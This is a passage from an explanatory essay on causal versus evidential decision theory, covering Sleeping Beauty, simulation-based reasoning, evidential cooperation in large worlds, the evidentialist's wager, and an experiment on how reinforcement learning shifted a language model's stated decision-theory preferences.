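An agent that missed its chance to commit before a split won't commit afterwards, even though it would have wanted its predecessor to do so. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with a brand that compels its bearers to cooperate. A common ancestor would want all its descendants to accept the brand. No such brands exist, but Armstrong thinks agents who can commit themselves, or program machines to decide for them, can achieve the same thing.

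His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which the agents who cannot contact each other are the same woman on different days. A researcher puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of that day and wakes her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell which day it is, and he offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose all her money goes to a single cause, so she doesn't mind which day she earns it.

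On Sunday, Beauty wants her later selves to buy at any price below about 67p. If they buy at £*x*, they gain £(1 − *x*) twice after tails and lose £*x* once after heads, so the expected profit is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 1.5*x* pounds. At 60p, for example, the plan earns 10p on average.

When she wakes up, a causal Beauty considers only the coupon in front of her. If she still thinks tails is 50% likely, a 60p coupon loses her 10p on average, so she turns it down. If she thinks tails is two thirds likely on waking, as many philosophers argue she should, she buys it without any commitment. Committing herself on Sunday causes both later selves to buy. Monday's Beauty cannot commit Tuesday's Beauty in this way, because Tuesday's Beauty would not remember a promise.

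In another version of the problem, a machine creates one Beauty if the coin lands heads and two, in separate rooms, if it lands tails. This version has no Sunday on which anyone could have made a commitment for them. Armstrong argues that they should still buy at the same prices, on the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, their options, the probabilities and the consequences are the same. In support, he imagines a Beauty who has forgotten everything before Monday. Intuitively, she shouldn't pay to get those memories back to help her decide.

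Son-of-CDT does not accept this principle. It cooperates with a twin copied after the self-modification and defects against one copied before, so if it didn't know when its twin was copied, it would pay to find out. The version without a Sunday is the one that applies to distant civilizations.

Armstrong proposes another way for unrelated agents to cooperate. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming because two agents who believe it will both cooperate, but "We will choose differently" is not, because two agents who believe it will both defect and so make it false. An agent that follows his anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

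This works well for two agents who already think this way. A CDT agent deciding whether to join them would only be giving something away, because its own acceptance of the linking doesn't make a distant agent accept it. Armstrong remarks that CDT can itself be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other agent will maximize its utility as if the two decisions were independent. Two CDT agents who believe this about each other will make it true.

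### When the agent may be a simulation

Sleeping Beauty doesn't know which of her waking selves she is. A predictor that simulates people can create the same kind of uncertainty in Newcomb's problem.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nearly perfect prediction would have this effect. A predictor could do moderately well using categories such as what people studied or which church they belong to. He thinks that to be right 99.99% of the time, she would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, along with surroundings that might affect them, such as a pencil whose lead breaks during a calculation. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, in which case someone deliberating about the boxes could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one.

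Suppose that the agent gives a probability *s* to being the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so taking one box is better by $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box is worse by $1,000. By CDT's own formula, the overall advantage of taking one box is:

*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

The advantage is positive when *s* is above 1/1001. With one simulation and one real participant, *s* is ½ and the advantage is $499,500. The agent takes one box without changing its decision rule, because it might be in the simulation, where its choice affects the contents of the box.

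The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail. If the researcher makes her prediction by running the agent's original code, an agent deciding whether to apply the patch might be the copy she is running. If it is the copy, applying the patch keeps the virus away and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, the patch costs it at most $50 million. A CDT agent therefore applies the patch if *s* is above one third. It declined before because it was certain that it was not the copy. It can still be certain if the researcher predicts its choice by analyzing the code without running it.

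These calculations assume that the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. A simulation that cares only about itself expects the predictor to switch it off whatever it chooses. Neal accepts that such an agent should decide as if it were the real participant, and under CDT it should then take both boxes. But he finds this indifference bizarre in someone who might be the real participant and whose thoughts are nearly the same in either case. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future either. The problem hardly arises for an agent that simply wants more art in the world, because its goal doesn't depend on whether it is real or simulated.

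It is uncertain whether anyone could simulate a person this well. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a physical state, and Neal expects that a slight inaccuracy would change some people's decisions. A program running on a digital computer in an artificial environment would be easy to copy exactly. If detailed simulations are possible but not conscious, anyone who is conscious knows that they are not a simulation. Neal would treat such a simulation like a prediction based on categories, and take both boxes.

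### How far self-locating beliefs can take CDT

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether this approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem, so that a CDT agent with reasonable beliefs about where it might be would follow the ex ante optimal policy in other problems too. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins, counting everything the policy is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

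They begin with a predictor who is only 75% accurate. We can model her as tossing a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the box at random. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An agent facing the boxes must then estimate the probability *s* that it is the simulation, and philosophers disagree about this for the same reason they disagree about Sleeping Beauty. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at ½ and divide it between the two agents who exist in that case, so *s* is ¼. "Thirders" give equal probability to the three positions the agent could be in, so *s* is ⅓. CDT takes one box on either view, since both values are far above the threshold of 1/1001.

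The disagreement matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose she simulates the agent with probability *t* and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged beforehand, taking one box gains $1,000,000 × *t* and loses $1,000, so it is the better policy if *t* is above 0.1%. For a thirder, *s* is *t*/(1 + *t*), which exceeds 1/1001 exactly when *t* is above 0.1%. For a halfer, *s* is *t*/2, so a causal halfer takes both boxes until *t* is nearly 0.2%. This illustrates why Cooper and colleagues build on a general form of thirding, in which the probability of being in a position is proportional to how often, on average, the agent occupies it.

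Their results cover any problem in which other parts of the world, which they call dependants, respond to the agent's policy. A policy can include randomizing, and the results depend on how the dependants respond to its probabilities:

| How the dependants respond | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| As if each sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and reacted to the samples | With generalized thirding, the ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT |
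| Continuously, without sudden jumps | Models with more and more simulations have CDT-compatible policies that come ever closer to an optimal one |
| Smoothly enough to have a rate of change everywhere | The optimal policy is compatible with CDT if the agent weights its chance of being each dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to it |

A policy is compatible with CDT here if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Bad policies can also pass this test. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The best plan, judged from outside, is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times and one box otherwise, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one. A CDT agent who expects its other versions to follow this plan has no causal reason to depart from it. But suppose it expects them all to take both boxes.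 If it is a simulation, its choice can't change the majority, and if it is real, taking one box would lose it $1,000. So it takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000.

Cooper and colleagues have an example in which a compatible policy is the worst one available. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times and did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three policies are compatible with CDT:

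| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68, the lowest possible |
| About 88% | 2.19, the highest possible |

Her beliefs about where she is allow her to follow the best policy but give her no reason to choose it over the other two.

The method's results also don't apply if a dependant's response can jump, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents who are completely certain to take just that box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in at least one such problem, the optimal policy is incompatible with CDT on any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. By "reasonable" they mean roughly that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that never occurs. They also assume that each dependant randomizes afresh every time it acts, and show that their results need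 this assumption.

### Identifying with a prediction

Another difficulty is that an agent may be able to work out its position from what it sees. Cooper and colleagues also mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only positions in which she would see what she now sees, she knows which twin she is, and a causal agent defects. She cooperates only if she gives some weight to being a person with the other shoes. Cooper and colleagues leave room for such beliefs, suggesting that if something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself, even if nobody has run a simulation.

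According to Neal, an agent has reason to think it might be in a simulation only if the predictor simulates its thoughts. A predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth may be accurate without doing so, and then the agent has no such reason. Cooper and colleagues note that, leaving aside uncertainty about being simulated, a CDT agent takes both boxes in that case and would not commit itself to one-boxing at any time after its birth.

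This disagreement matters because an agent that identified with everyone whose choice matched its own could cooperate across the universe while still following CDT. Suppose a player in the donation game has 19 distant counterparts who are certain to choose as she does, and she assigns a probability of 1/20 to being each of the 20. If she is one of the other 19, sending C pays the original player $2. If she is the original, it costs her $5. The average gain is 19/20 × $2 − 1/20 × $5 = $1.65, so she sends C.

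To believe this, though, she would have to think she might be someone on another planet, with a different body and history, who is still trying to increase the original player's bank balance. She has plenty of evidence that she isn't. The real inhabitants of distant galaxies also have their own goals, whereas a simulation of the player shares the player's goals. A causal agent could adopt the belief because it leads to better results, but those results wouldn't be evidence that it is true.

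### A simulator beyond the light cone

Literal simulation could still connect a CDT agent with a civilization that it seems unable to reach. Suppose the civilization simulates the agent and cooperates if the simulation does. The original agent can't affect the civilization, but the simulated one runs on the civilization's computers and has the civilization's decision in its future light cone. An agent that doesn't know which one it is therefore doesn't know whether it can affect that decision.

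If *b* is the value of the civilization's cooperation and *c* is what the agent gives up by cooperating, the agent's expected gain from the possibility that it is the simulation is *s* × *b*, and its expected loss from the possibility that it is the original is (1 − *s*) × *c*. Cooperating is worthwhile when *s* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). That threshold is 1/1001 with Newcomb's payoffs and one third with those of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

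Newcomb's predictor can examine the person she simulates, but a civilization that has never received a signal from the agent can't examine the agent. It would have to work out from physics what agents might exist elsewhere, or simulate so many possible worlds that one of them happened to be the agent's. The simulation would have to include everything the agent can observe, even the distant galaxies it sees through telescopes, or else the agent could tell that it was the original. The agent would also have to care about what the civilization does outside the simulation.

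The civilization must also reciprocate the simulation's cooperation. Neal sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no real money, though he thinks this would be a major worry in reality. A civilization might simulate people like us for entertainment or to study history, and ignore whether they were generous to strangers. It might even reward those who were not. The relevant *s* is therefore much smaller than the agent's probability of being in a simulation. It is the probability of being simulated by a civilization that would reciprocate cooperation, minus the probability of being simulated by one that would do the reverse. If *b* is large enough, this *s* could still be sufficient, and a CDT agent would then cooperate for ordinary causal reasons.

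Oesterheld describes the writer Paul Almond's suggestion that a civilization could run many simulated worlds in which it treats the inhabitants kindly and gives them an afterlife. Doing so would be evidence that other civilizations do the same, and therefore that the civilization is itself in a kind simulation. That evidence gives a CDT agent no reason to run such simulations, because whoever might be simulating it has already decided to do so, and running its own simulations has no effect on that decision.

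Most of the civilizations relevant to evidential cooperation would not be simulating us, only reasoning in similar ways. David Lewis argued that this is enough to make a prisoner's dilemma a kind of Newcomb's problem, because each prisoner serves as a rough simulation of the other. Neal replies with a story about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each of whom can let a payment of $1,000,000 go to the other or cancel it and take $1,000 for herself. Sue's choice is some evidence of what Alice will do, but it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of the same type. Sue's thinking doesn't simulate Alice in particular, so Alice has no reason to suspect that she exists only in Sue's thoughts. A CDT agent in Alice's place would take the $1,000, but an EDT agent would cooperate if doing so raised its estimate of Sue's chance of cooperating by more than 0.1 percentage points.

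## What an agent that starts out causal gives up

A CDT agent judges that it loses nothing by refusing to help distant civilizations, because it keeps the resources it would have spent on them and its refusal doesn't change what they do. An EDT agent with the same values would take its refusal as evidence that many similar agents are also refusing, and might count that as an enormous loss. The size of the loss depends on how many agents reason similarly, how closely their choices match the EDT agent's, and whether they would help with things it values.

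### How weak correlations add up

Few agents in a large universe are near-copies of one another, and many have probably never thought about superrationality. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of them don't correlate with us on this decision. If that still leaves a billion who do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Some of our help will go to agents who would never have helped anyone, but this doesn't reduce the 10 million.

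The argument resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else, but Oesterheld replies that a small effect on each of a billion agents almost guarantees a large total effect, as long as the effects are mostly independent. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, we can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. The objection would be fair if we had a small chance of influencing everyone and otherwise influenced nobody. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, calls this an unlikely view unless one is already very confident in CDT.

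Our cooperation could also be evidence that some agents defect. Oesterheld doubts that such negative correlations are common, and shows that there is a limit to how much they can matter. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they vary together. Among *n* agents, the sum of the average agent's covariances with all the others can't be less than −¼, but it can be as high as (*n* − 1)/4. For a billion agents, these limits are −0.25 and almost 250 million.

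Ten million more cooperators are worth something to the agent only if some of them help its values. As an illustrative calculation, suppose that the billion agents hold 1,000 different sets of values, with a million agents to each set. An agent can produce 1 unit of value by spending its resources on its own cause, or 3 units by spending them on one of the other causes, picked at random. If our agent cares about art, its decision to cooperate is evidence of the following:

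| Who changes their behaviour | How many | Change in art |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops producing art | 1 | −1 |
| Other art lovers stop producing art | about 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Agents with other values start producing art | about 10,000 | +30,000 |

An EDT agent adds up all three rows and expects to gain about 20,000 units. A CDT agent counts only the first row, so it expects to lose 1 unit.

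With only two agents, a correlation this weak would be useless. Oesterheld calculates that if each agent has an 80% chance of doing what the other does, helping is worthwhile only if the recipient gains more than 5/3 of what the helper gives up. If one agent's cooperation raises the other's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, the recipient must gain more than 100 times what the helper gives up. In the example with a billion agents, the gain only has to be slightly larger than the loss, because the agent's own sacrifice is such a small part of the total.

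Calculations of what an agent gives up by being causal assume that it cares about what happens outside its light cone. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Finnveden, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. It considers agents with "universe-wide values", who would let effects outside their light cone dominate their choices if they could have a large enough impact there. An agent that cares mainly about its own surroundings gives up much less by being causal.

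Supporters of ECL have guessed at its practical value. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his own resources and those of the agents who share his values and whose choices strongly correlate with his. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the case for working on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. These personal guesses are far more modest than the number of agents might suggest, since a larger universe contains more agents who might help us but also more agents with claims on their help.

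Oesterheld's example calculation illustrates this. Each of *n* perfectly correlated agents with different goals can either produce *b*ᵤ units for itself or give *b*ₒ units to each of *k* others, chosen at random. If all give, each agent can expect to receive *k* × *b*ₒ units. Giving is therefore better when *k* × *b*ₒ exceeds *b*ᵤ, however large *n* is.

### Would the help come anyway?

A causal agent might hope to receive help without giving any. Distant cooperators can't see what it does, and superrational cooperation doesn't require them to get anything back from the agents they help.

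Oesterheld illustrates this with a donation ladder. Omega writes to a long list of people, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person on the list. Nobody can repay their benefactor. But a participant who doesn't know her position probably has a predecessor who reasons about the same choice in much the same way. If she gives, she can expect that her predecessor gave too and that she will get $5. A causal participant keeps the $2, and he gets $7 in total if his predecessor is superrational.

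The ladder is less stable if people know their positions. The first person has no predecessor, so she keeps the $2. The second works this out and does the same, and so on down the list, unless the participants are updateless.

Superrational cooperators may stop helping the causal participant if they can identify him. Oesterheld argues that they can safely exclude agents who never cooperate superrationally, because each cooperator knows that this rule will not exclude her. A rule that also excluded some cooperators would be risky, because a cooperator who looked for excuses to leave others out would have reason to expect that they were doing the same to her.

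But distant cooperators mostly help causes, and it is hard to exclude an individual from the benefits. A civilization that fosters art in its own galaxy benefits every art lover who cares what happens there, including causal agents. Oesterheld recommends that cooperators all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. That sum will include art if enough cooperators love it, but if only causal agents do, nobody else has a superrational reason to produce any.

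In the example with a billion agents, universal cooperation would produce 3 million units of art. Suppose instead that all million art lovers are causal and everyone else cooperates. If the others still include art among the causes they help, the total rises to 4 million, because the art lovers produce 1 million units themselves and receive 3 million from the others. If the others exclude art, the total is only 1 million. A single causal art lover among a million superrational ones would hardly affect whether the other agents included art, so it could expect to benefit from their cooperation without cooperating itself.

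A CDT agent that loves art treats the amount of help art gets from outside the agent's light cone as a fixed fact, so it can free-ride without expecting that help to shrink. An EDT agent can't, because its decision to free-ride would be evidence that other art lovers were deciding to do the same.

### Agents who share the agent's values

The three-row calculation assumed that the agent's choice is equally good evidence about everyone. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He is sceptical that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and thinks this scepticism probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

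Suppose the agent's cooperation raises other art lovers' chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points, and everyone else's by only 1. About 100,000 art lovers then stop producing art, while outsiders still produce only 30,000 extra units. An EDT agent would refuse to cooperate, because it would expect a net loss of about 70,000 units. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile only if the correlation with art lovers is less than about three times the correlation with outsiders. A larger universe doesn't change this, because it increases the gains and losses by the same factor.

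Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023, gives a reason to expect such a difference. Buhler accepts that people should in theory cooperate in this way, but denies that it should change their priorities in practice. For it to do so, three things must be true:

- A person must have a fair number of counterparts whose decisions are evidentially linked to hers but whose values differ from hers.
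- She must be able to find out what they value and how common each set of values is.
- She must know what she could do to serve a compromise between those values and her own better than she would by simply pursuing her own.

Buhler mainly attacks the second condition. For one agent's choice to be evidence of another's, the two must share a decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have seen similar evidence. Such similarity is fragile in people, since the same argument may or may not persuade someone depending on her mood or on who presents it. Alice's choice in a prisoner's dilemma after lunch is more likely to match the choice she would have made before lunch than that of a random superrational alien. Buhler concludes that linked decisions usually come from a shared origin, much as two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor. But a shared origin also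 tends to produce shared values, so the counterparts whose choices match Alice's are not a representative sample of superrational agents. If she tries to guess and serve their values, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from trade.

Oesterheld had considered the worry that we might correlate only with near-copies. He replied that very different kinds of minds can share a decision theory, and that an EDT agent can have any values. Buhler grants this but argues that a common decision theory is not enough. Another reply is that even a narrow group of counterparts might have values typical of a much larger group, such as all evolved civilizations. Buhler would find this surprising, since these counterparts reached similar decisions by an unusually narrow route.

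Neither side has measured these correlations, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Buhler's case relies heavily on human thinking being erratic, so it is weaker for an AI that reasons the same way every time. He posted the essay with a warning that it might not reflect his current views, and he thinks DiGiovanni has since made the same case better.

### Choosing a compromise without talking

Even agents whose decisions are strongly correlated may not know what cooperating would consist of. Oesterheld's example is a game in which three players trade cake without communicating. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes them equally. Player 1 starts with one cake of each flavour, player 2 with three vanilla cakes and player 3 with one strawberry cake. Counting each player's less preferred flavour as 1 unit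 per cake, we can compare keeping everything with two possible trades:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone keeps their cake** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla, 2 gets one strawberry, 3 gets two vanilla** | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **1 gets two vanilla, 2 gets one and a half strawberry, 3 gets half a strawberry and two vanilla** | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

CDT players keep their cake, although everyone would prefer either trade. Player 1 prefers the first trade and the others prefer the second. Infinitely many other trades would also benefit everyone, so a player who decides to be generous still has to guess which trade the others have in mind.

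Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant. It replies that agents don't have to match one another's concrete actions, because each can commit to doing its best for the combined values of all the agents it is cooperating with. Agents in very different circumstances could all consider this abstract commitment, so if one agent made it, that would be evidence that others had too.

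A commenter on that page doubts that this works for humans. Suppose you make the commitment today, and next year you face a concrete choice between your own values and other agents' values. That choice will be evidence about people facing the same choice, but perhaps not about who made the abstract commitment. So you may then have no evidential reason to keep your commitment. An agent that can rewrite itself could avoid this problem by making the commitment binding.

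Despite interest in these questions, ECL has not become a settled research programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists publications from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview* of work on ECL, but says there that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Betting on evidential decision theory

An agent might think CDT is probably right without being certain. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors have argued that such an agent should often do what EDT recommends. They call this argument the evidentialist's wager, and *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* summarizes it in three steps. An agent unsure which theory is right should weight how good each option is on each theory by its confidence in that theory. The stakes are much higher on EDT, because the agent's choice is evidence about the choices of so many others. So even a small credence in EDT can determine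 what the agent should do.

In the example with a billion agents and equal correlations, cooperating is worth about +20,000 units by EDT and −1 by CDT. If the agent gives EDT a probability of *p*, the weighted value of cooperating is:

20,000*p* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is above about 0.005%. An agent that is 99% confident in CDT values cooperation at about +199 units, so it cooperates.

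The main objection is that the two figures may not be comparable. The formula gives one unit under EDT the same weight as one unit under CDT, and nothing in either theory justifies this. If we instead rescale the figures so that the choice matters equally under both theories, cooperating is worth +1 under EDT and −1 under CDT, and the agent cooperates only if it thinks EDT is more likely than not to be correct.

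Defenders of the wager can answer that both theories use the same utility function, so a unit of art has the same utility on either one. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This makes them easier to compare than moral theories that value different things. But the agent is weighing how strong a reason to act each theory gives it, and someone could accept that the art has the same utility on both while denying that the strengths of these reasons can be measured on a common scale.

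The wager can also seem fanatical, since it lets a theory that the agent almost certainly rejects determine what it does. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this criticism when the agent has very high confidence in CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager, but argues that such high confidence isn't justified.

The wager magnifies whatever EDT recommends, and EDT might not recommend cooperating. When the correlation is stronger among art lovers, cooperating is worth −70,000 by EDT and −1 by CDT, so no mixture of the two favours it. Infinite worlds are also a problem, because if infinitely many copies of the agent each gain $1 for its cause, the total is infinite, and by ordinary cardinal arithmetic it is no larger if each gains $2. Some accounts of infinite value avoid this result, but none is fully satisfactory.

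An agent that accepts the wager would evaluate changes to itself in the same way, so it might well rewrite itself to cooperate with distant civilizations. But such an agent isn't purely causal to begin with. A pure CDT agent would reject both the wager and Kment's hybrid theory, because adopting either would lose it 1 unit and gain it nothing.

### Whether to build a causal AI

People working on AI safety have debated whether it would matter if an advanced AI started out with CDT. One side thinks we could build the AI as a causal decision theorist and let it repair itself, so we don't have to solve decision theory first. On this view, CDT is the best rule if the AI's code affects the world only through the actions it produces. If the code also matters in other ways, for instance because someone will read it, a CDT agent will notice and replace itself with whatever program is best. One defender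 put the chance of lasting success at over 99%, assuming the AI is superintelligent and shares our goals.

Critics object that some dilemmas can't be repaired this way. An AI that starts out in prisoner's dilemmas with distant civilizations stays in them, and so do its successors. The AI will therefore never get anything from causally disjoint parts of the universe, except by accident. If those regions contain most of the value the AI could have secured, as some critics believe, the loss could be catastrophic.

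The defender agrees that a causal AI would never optimize regions it can't reach, but says that nothing else we do optimizes them either. On this view, an agent that changes its decision rule changes which algorithm its hardware runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, since that is a matter of mathematics. The defender admits they would rather be someone who would cooperate with a twin, but sees no way to become that person while still believing this argument.

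A critic answers that cooperating doesn't require anyone to change mathematics. The critic points out that the future is also fixed in a deterministic world, and that this would be a poor reason to walk off a cliff. The critic adds that the alternatives CDT considers are no more real than those logical decision theories consider, since the agent will do only one thing. The defender replies that an agent's choice at least affects the physical world but can't change mathematics.

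The two sides make the same prediction about how the AI will treat distant civilizations, but disagree about whether this is a loss. The defender would first make sure that AI doesn't destroy the world we can affect, and points out that nobody has fully specified functional decision theory. The critic agrees that avoiding catastrophe comes first, but sees no reason to think a causal AI would be safer than a functional one.

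Decision theory has several fixed points, meaning rules that an agent would keep if it were free to change them. A CDT agent that improves itself ends up with Son-of-CDT rather than functional decision theory, and an EDT agent would end up with a different rule again. An AI's decision theory may therefore be like its values, in that greater intelligence alone needn't lead it to the one we would have wanted. Others expect much more convergence. They compare decision rules to the starting assumptions of people who learn from evidence. Such people mostly come to agree unless some of them gave the truth a probability of zero.

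An AI could also change its decision theory because it found an argument convincing. In a comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, one reader recommends making AIs philosophically competent and letting them work out the right decision theory before they make highly consequential choices. Such an AI wouldn't judge each theory only by the causal effects of adopting it. It might start out causal, conclude that CDT is mistaken, and then cooperate with distant civilizations.

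### What training does to a model's decision theory

Researchers have begun to test which decision theory language models favour and whether training can change it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs that earn higher rewards more likely.

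The researchers gave Kimi 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. In one, two market vendors must each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The payoffs were:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at a time. They graded each answer by its average points against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

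Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it earns about −0.07 on average. A defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and earns about 1.07. The average grade is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperate, each earns 1, but no answer is above average, so training reinforces none of them. The method compares each answer with the others as they are, much as a CDT agent holds its twin's choice fixed, and never rewards the group for cooperating together.

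The training took 70 steps and had effects beyond the game. The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. They also used the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. An answer to these questions can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

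The effect of training depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered yes, even after training, when asked whether Less Wrong, many of whose users favour non-causal theories, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. Its written reasoning suggests that it came to agree that cooperation is rational while working through the question. A model that gives such different answers to similar questions may not have a settled decision theory. The experiment also didn't test how Kimi would rewrite its own decision rule.

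When Kimi favoured a non-causal theory, it usually chose functional or updateless decision theory over EDT. Asked the same question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. So these two models do not start out causal, at least in their stated choices.

The researchers present their result only as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment, designed so that the effect could be observed with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training could have a similar effect, and there might be far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT could also be much weaker and noisier. Companies might easily be able to override the effect by training for the decision theory they want.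 The researchers suggest that one team try to produce the effect under more realistic conditions while another tests ways to prevent it.

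## Whether the refusal counts against causal decision theory

Critics often object that CDT advises its own followers to abandon it, because an agent that expects to meet a predictor or a copy of itself has reason to rewrite itself first. This objection doesn't apply when the other agents are outside the light cone, because a CDT agent then judges that keeping its decision rule is better than changing it. A critic who thinks the agent should cooperate with distant civilizations has to show that its choice is wrong by a standard other than CDT.

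Programmers who reasoned causally would also build an agent that refuses to cooperate with a distant civilization, because their code has no more effect on that civilization than the agent's later changes to itself do. In Retro Blackmail, by contrast, the programmers could have prevented the agent's losses by writing different code at the start.

Some philosophers excuse the losses of standard decision theory by saying that the agent had no way to bind itself. Meacham points out that this excuse doesn't cover every case. If Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, even an agent that can bind itself at any moment of its life will take both boxes, and will usually get only $1,000. An agent facing distant civilizations is in the same position. Its defenders can't excuse its losses by saying that it couldn't bind itself, so they have to say that refusing to trade is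 right.

### Twins light years apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay prompted Soares's notes on controlling the past, thinks one case is enough to show that CDT is wrong. In this case, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it far away, and gives you both the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. The rooms are so far apart that a light signal sent when one of you chooses would reach the other only after it has chosen.

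Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on your copy's. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail no matter what you tried. Your choices about the money will match too, so you will each get either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to defect.

Carlsmith particularly objects to CDT agents choosing by expected values that they don't actually expect to get. Suppose you start out 99% sure that your copy will defect. By the causal formula, taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. But you know that if you send the million you will also receive one, so you shouldn't expect to get $10,000.

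Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on self-modification, and it works equally well before and after the copying. Before being copied, a CDT agent would commit to cooperating with its copy, even if the copy was going to end up light years away. But two identical agents that arose independently would never have had the chance to make such a commitment, and the argument applies to them too.

A causal theorist can accept everything about the whiteboards and still defect. Suppose both twins defect. Carlsmith says that only matching choices were possible. But the program is deterministic, so with those inputs mutual cooperation was just as impossible as one twin cooperating alone. To work out what would have happened if you had cooperated, we have to imagine changing something that was already fixed. The causal theorist changes your act and leaves your copy's alone, while Carlsmith lets both change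 together, and determinism doesn't settle which of these we should do.

Carlsmith thinks the argument survives small differences between the twins, such as copying errors or different-coloured hats, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated. He admits that the intuition is strongest when the twins act identically. A civilization that reasons only somewhat as we do would not write the same things on its whiteboards as we write on ours. If the twin case refutes CDT, it removes the causal argument for refusing to help such civilizations, but whether we should help them would still depend on how strongly their choices correlate with ours.

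### The claim that identical algorithms cannot diverge

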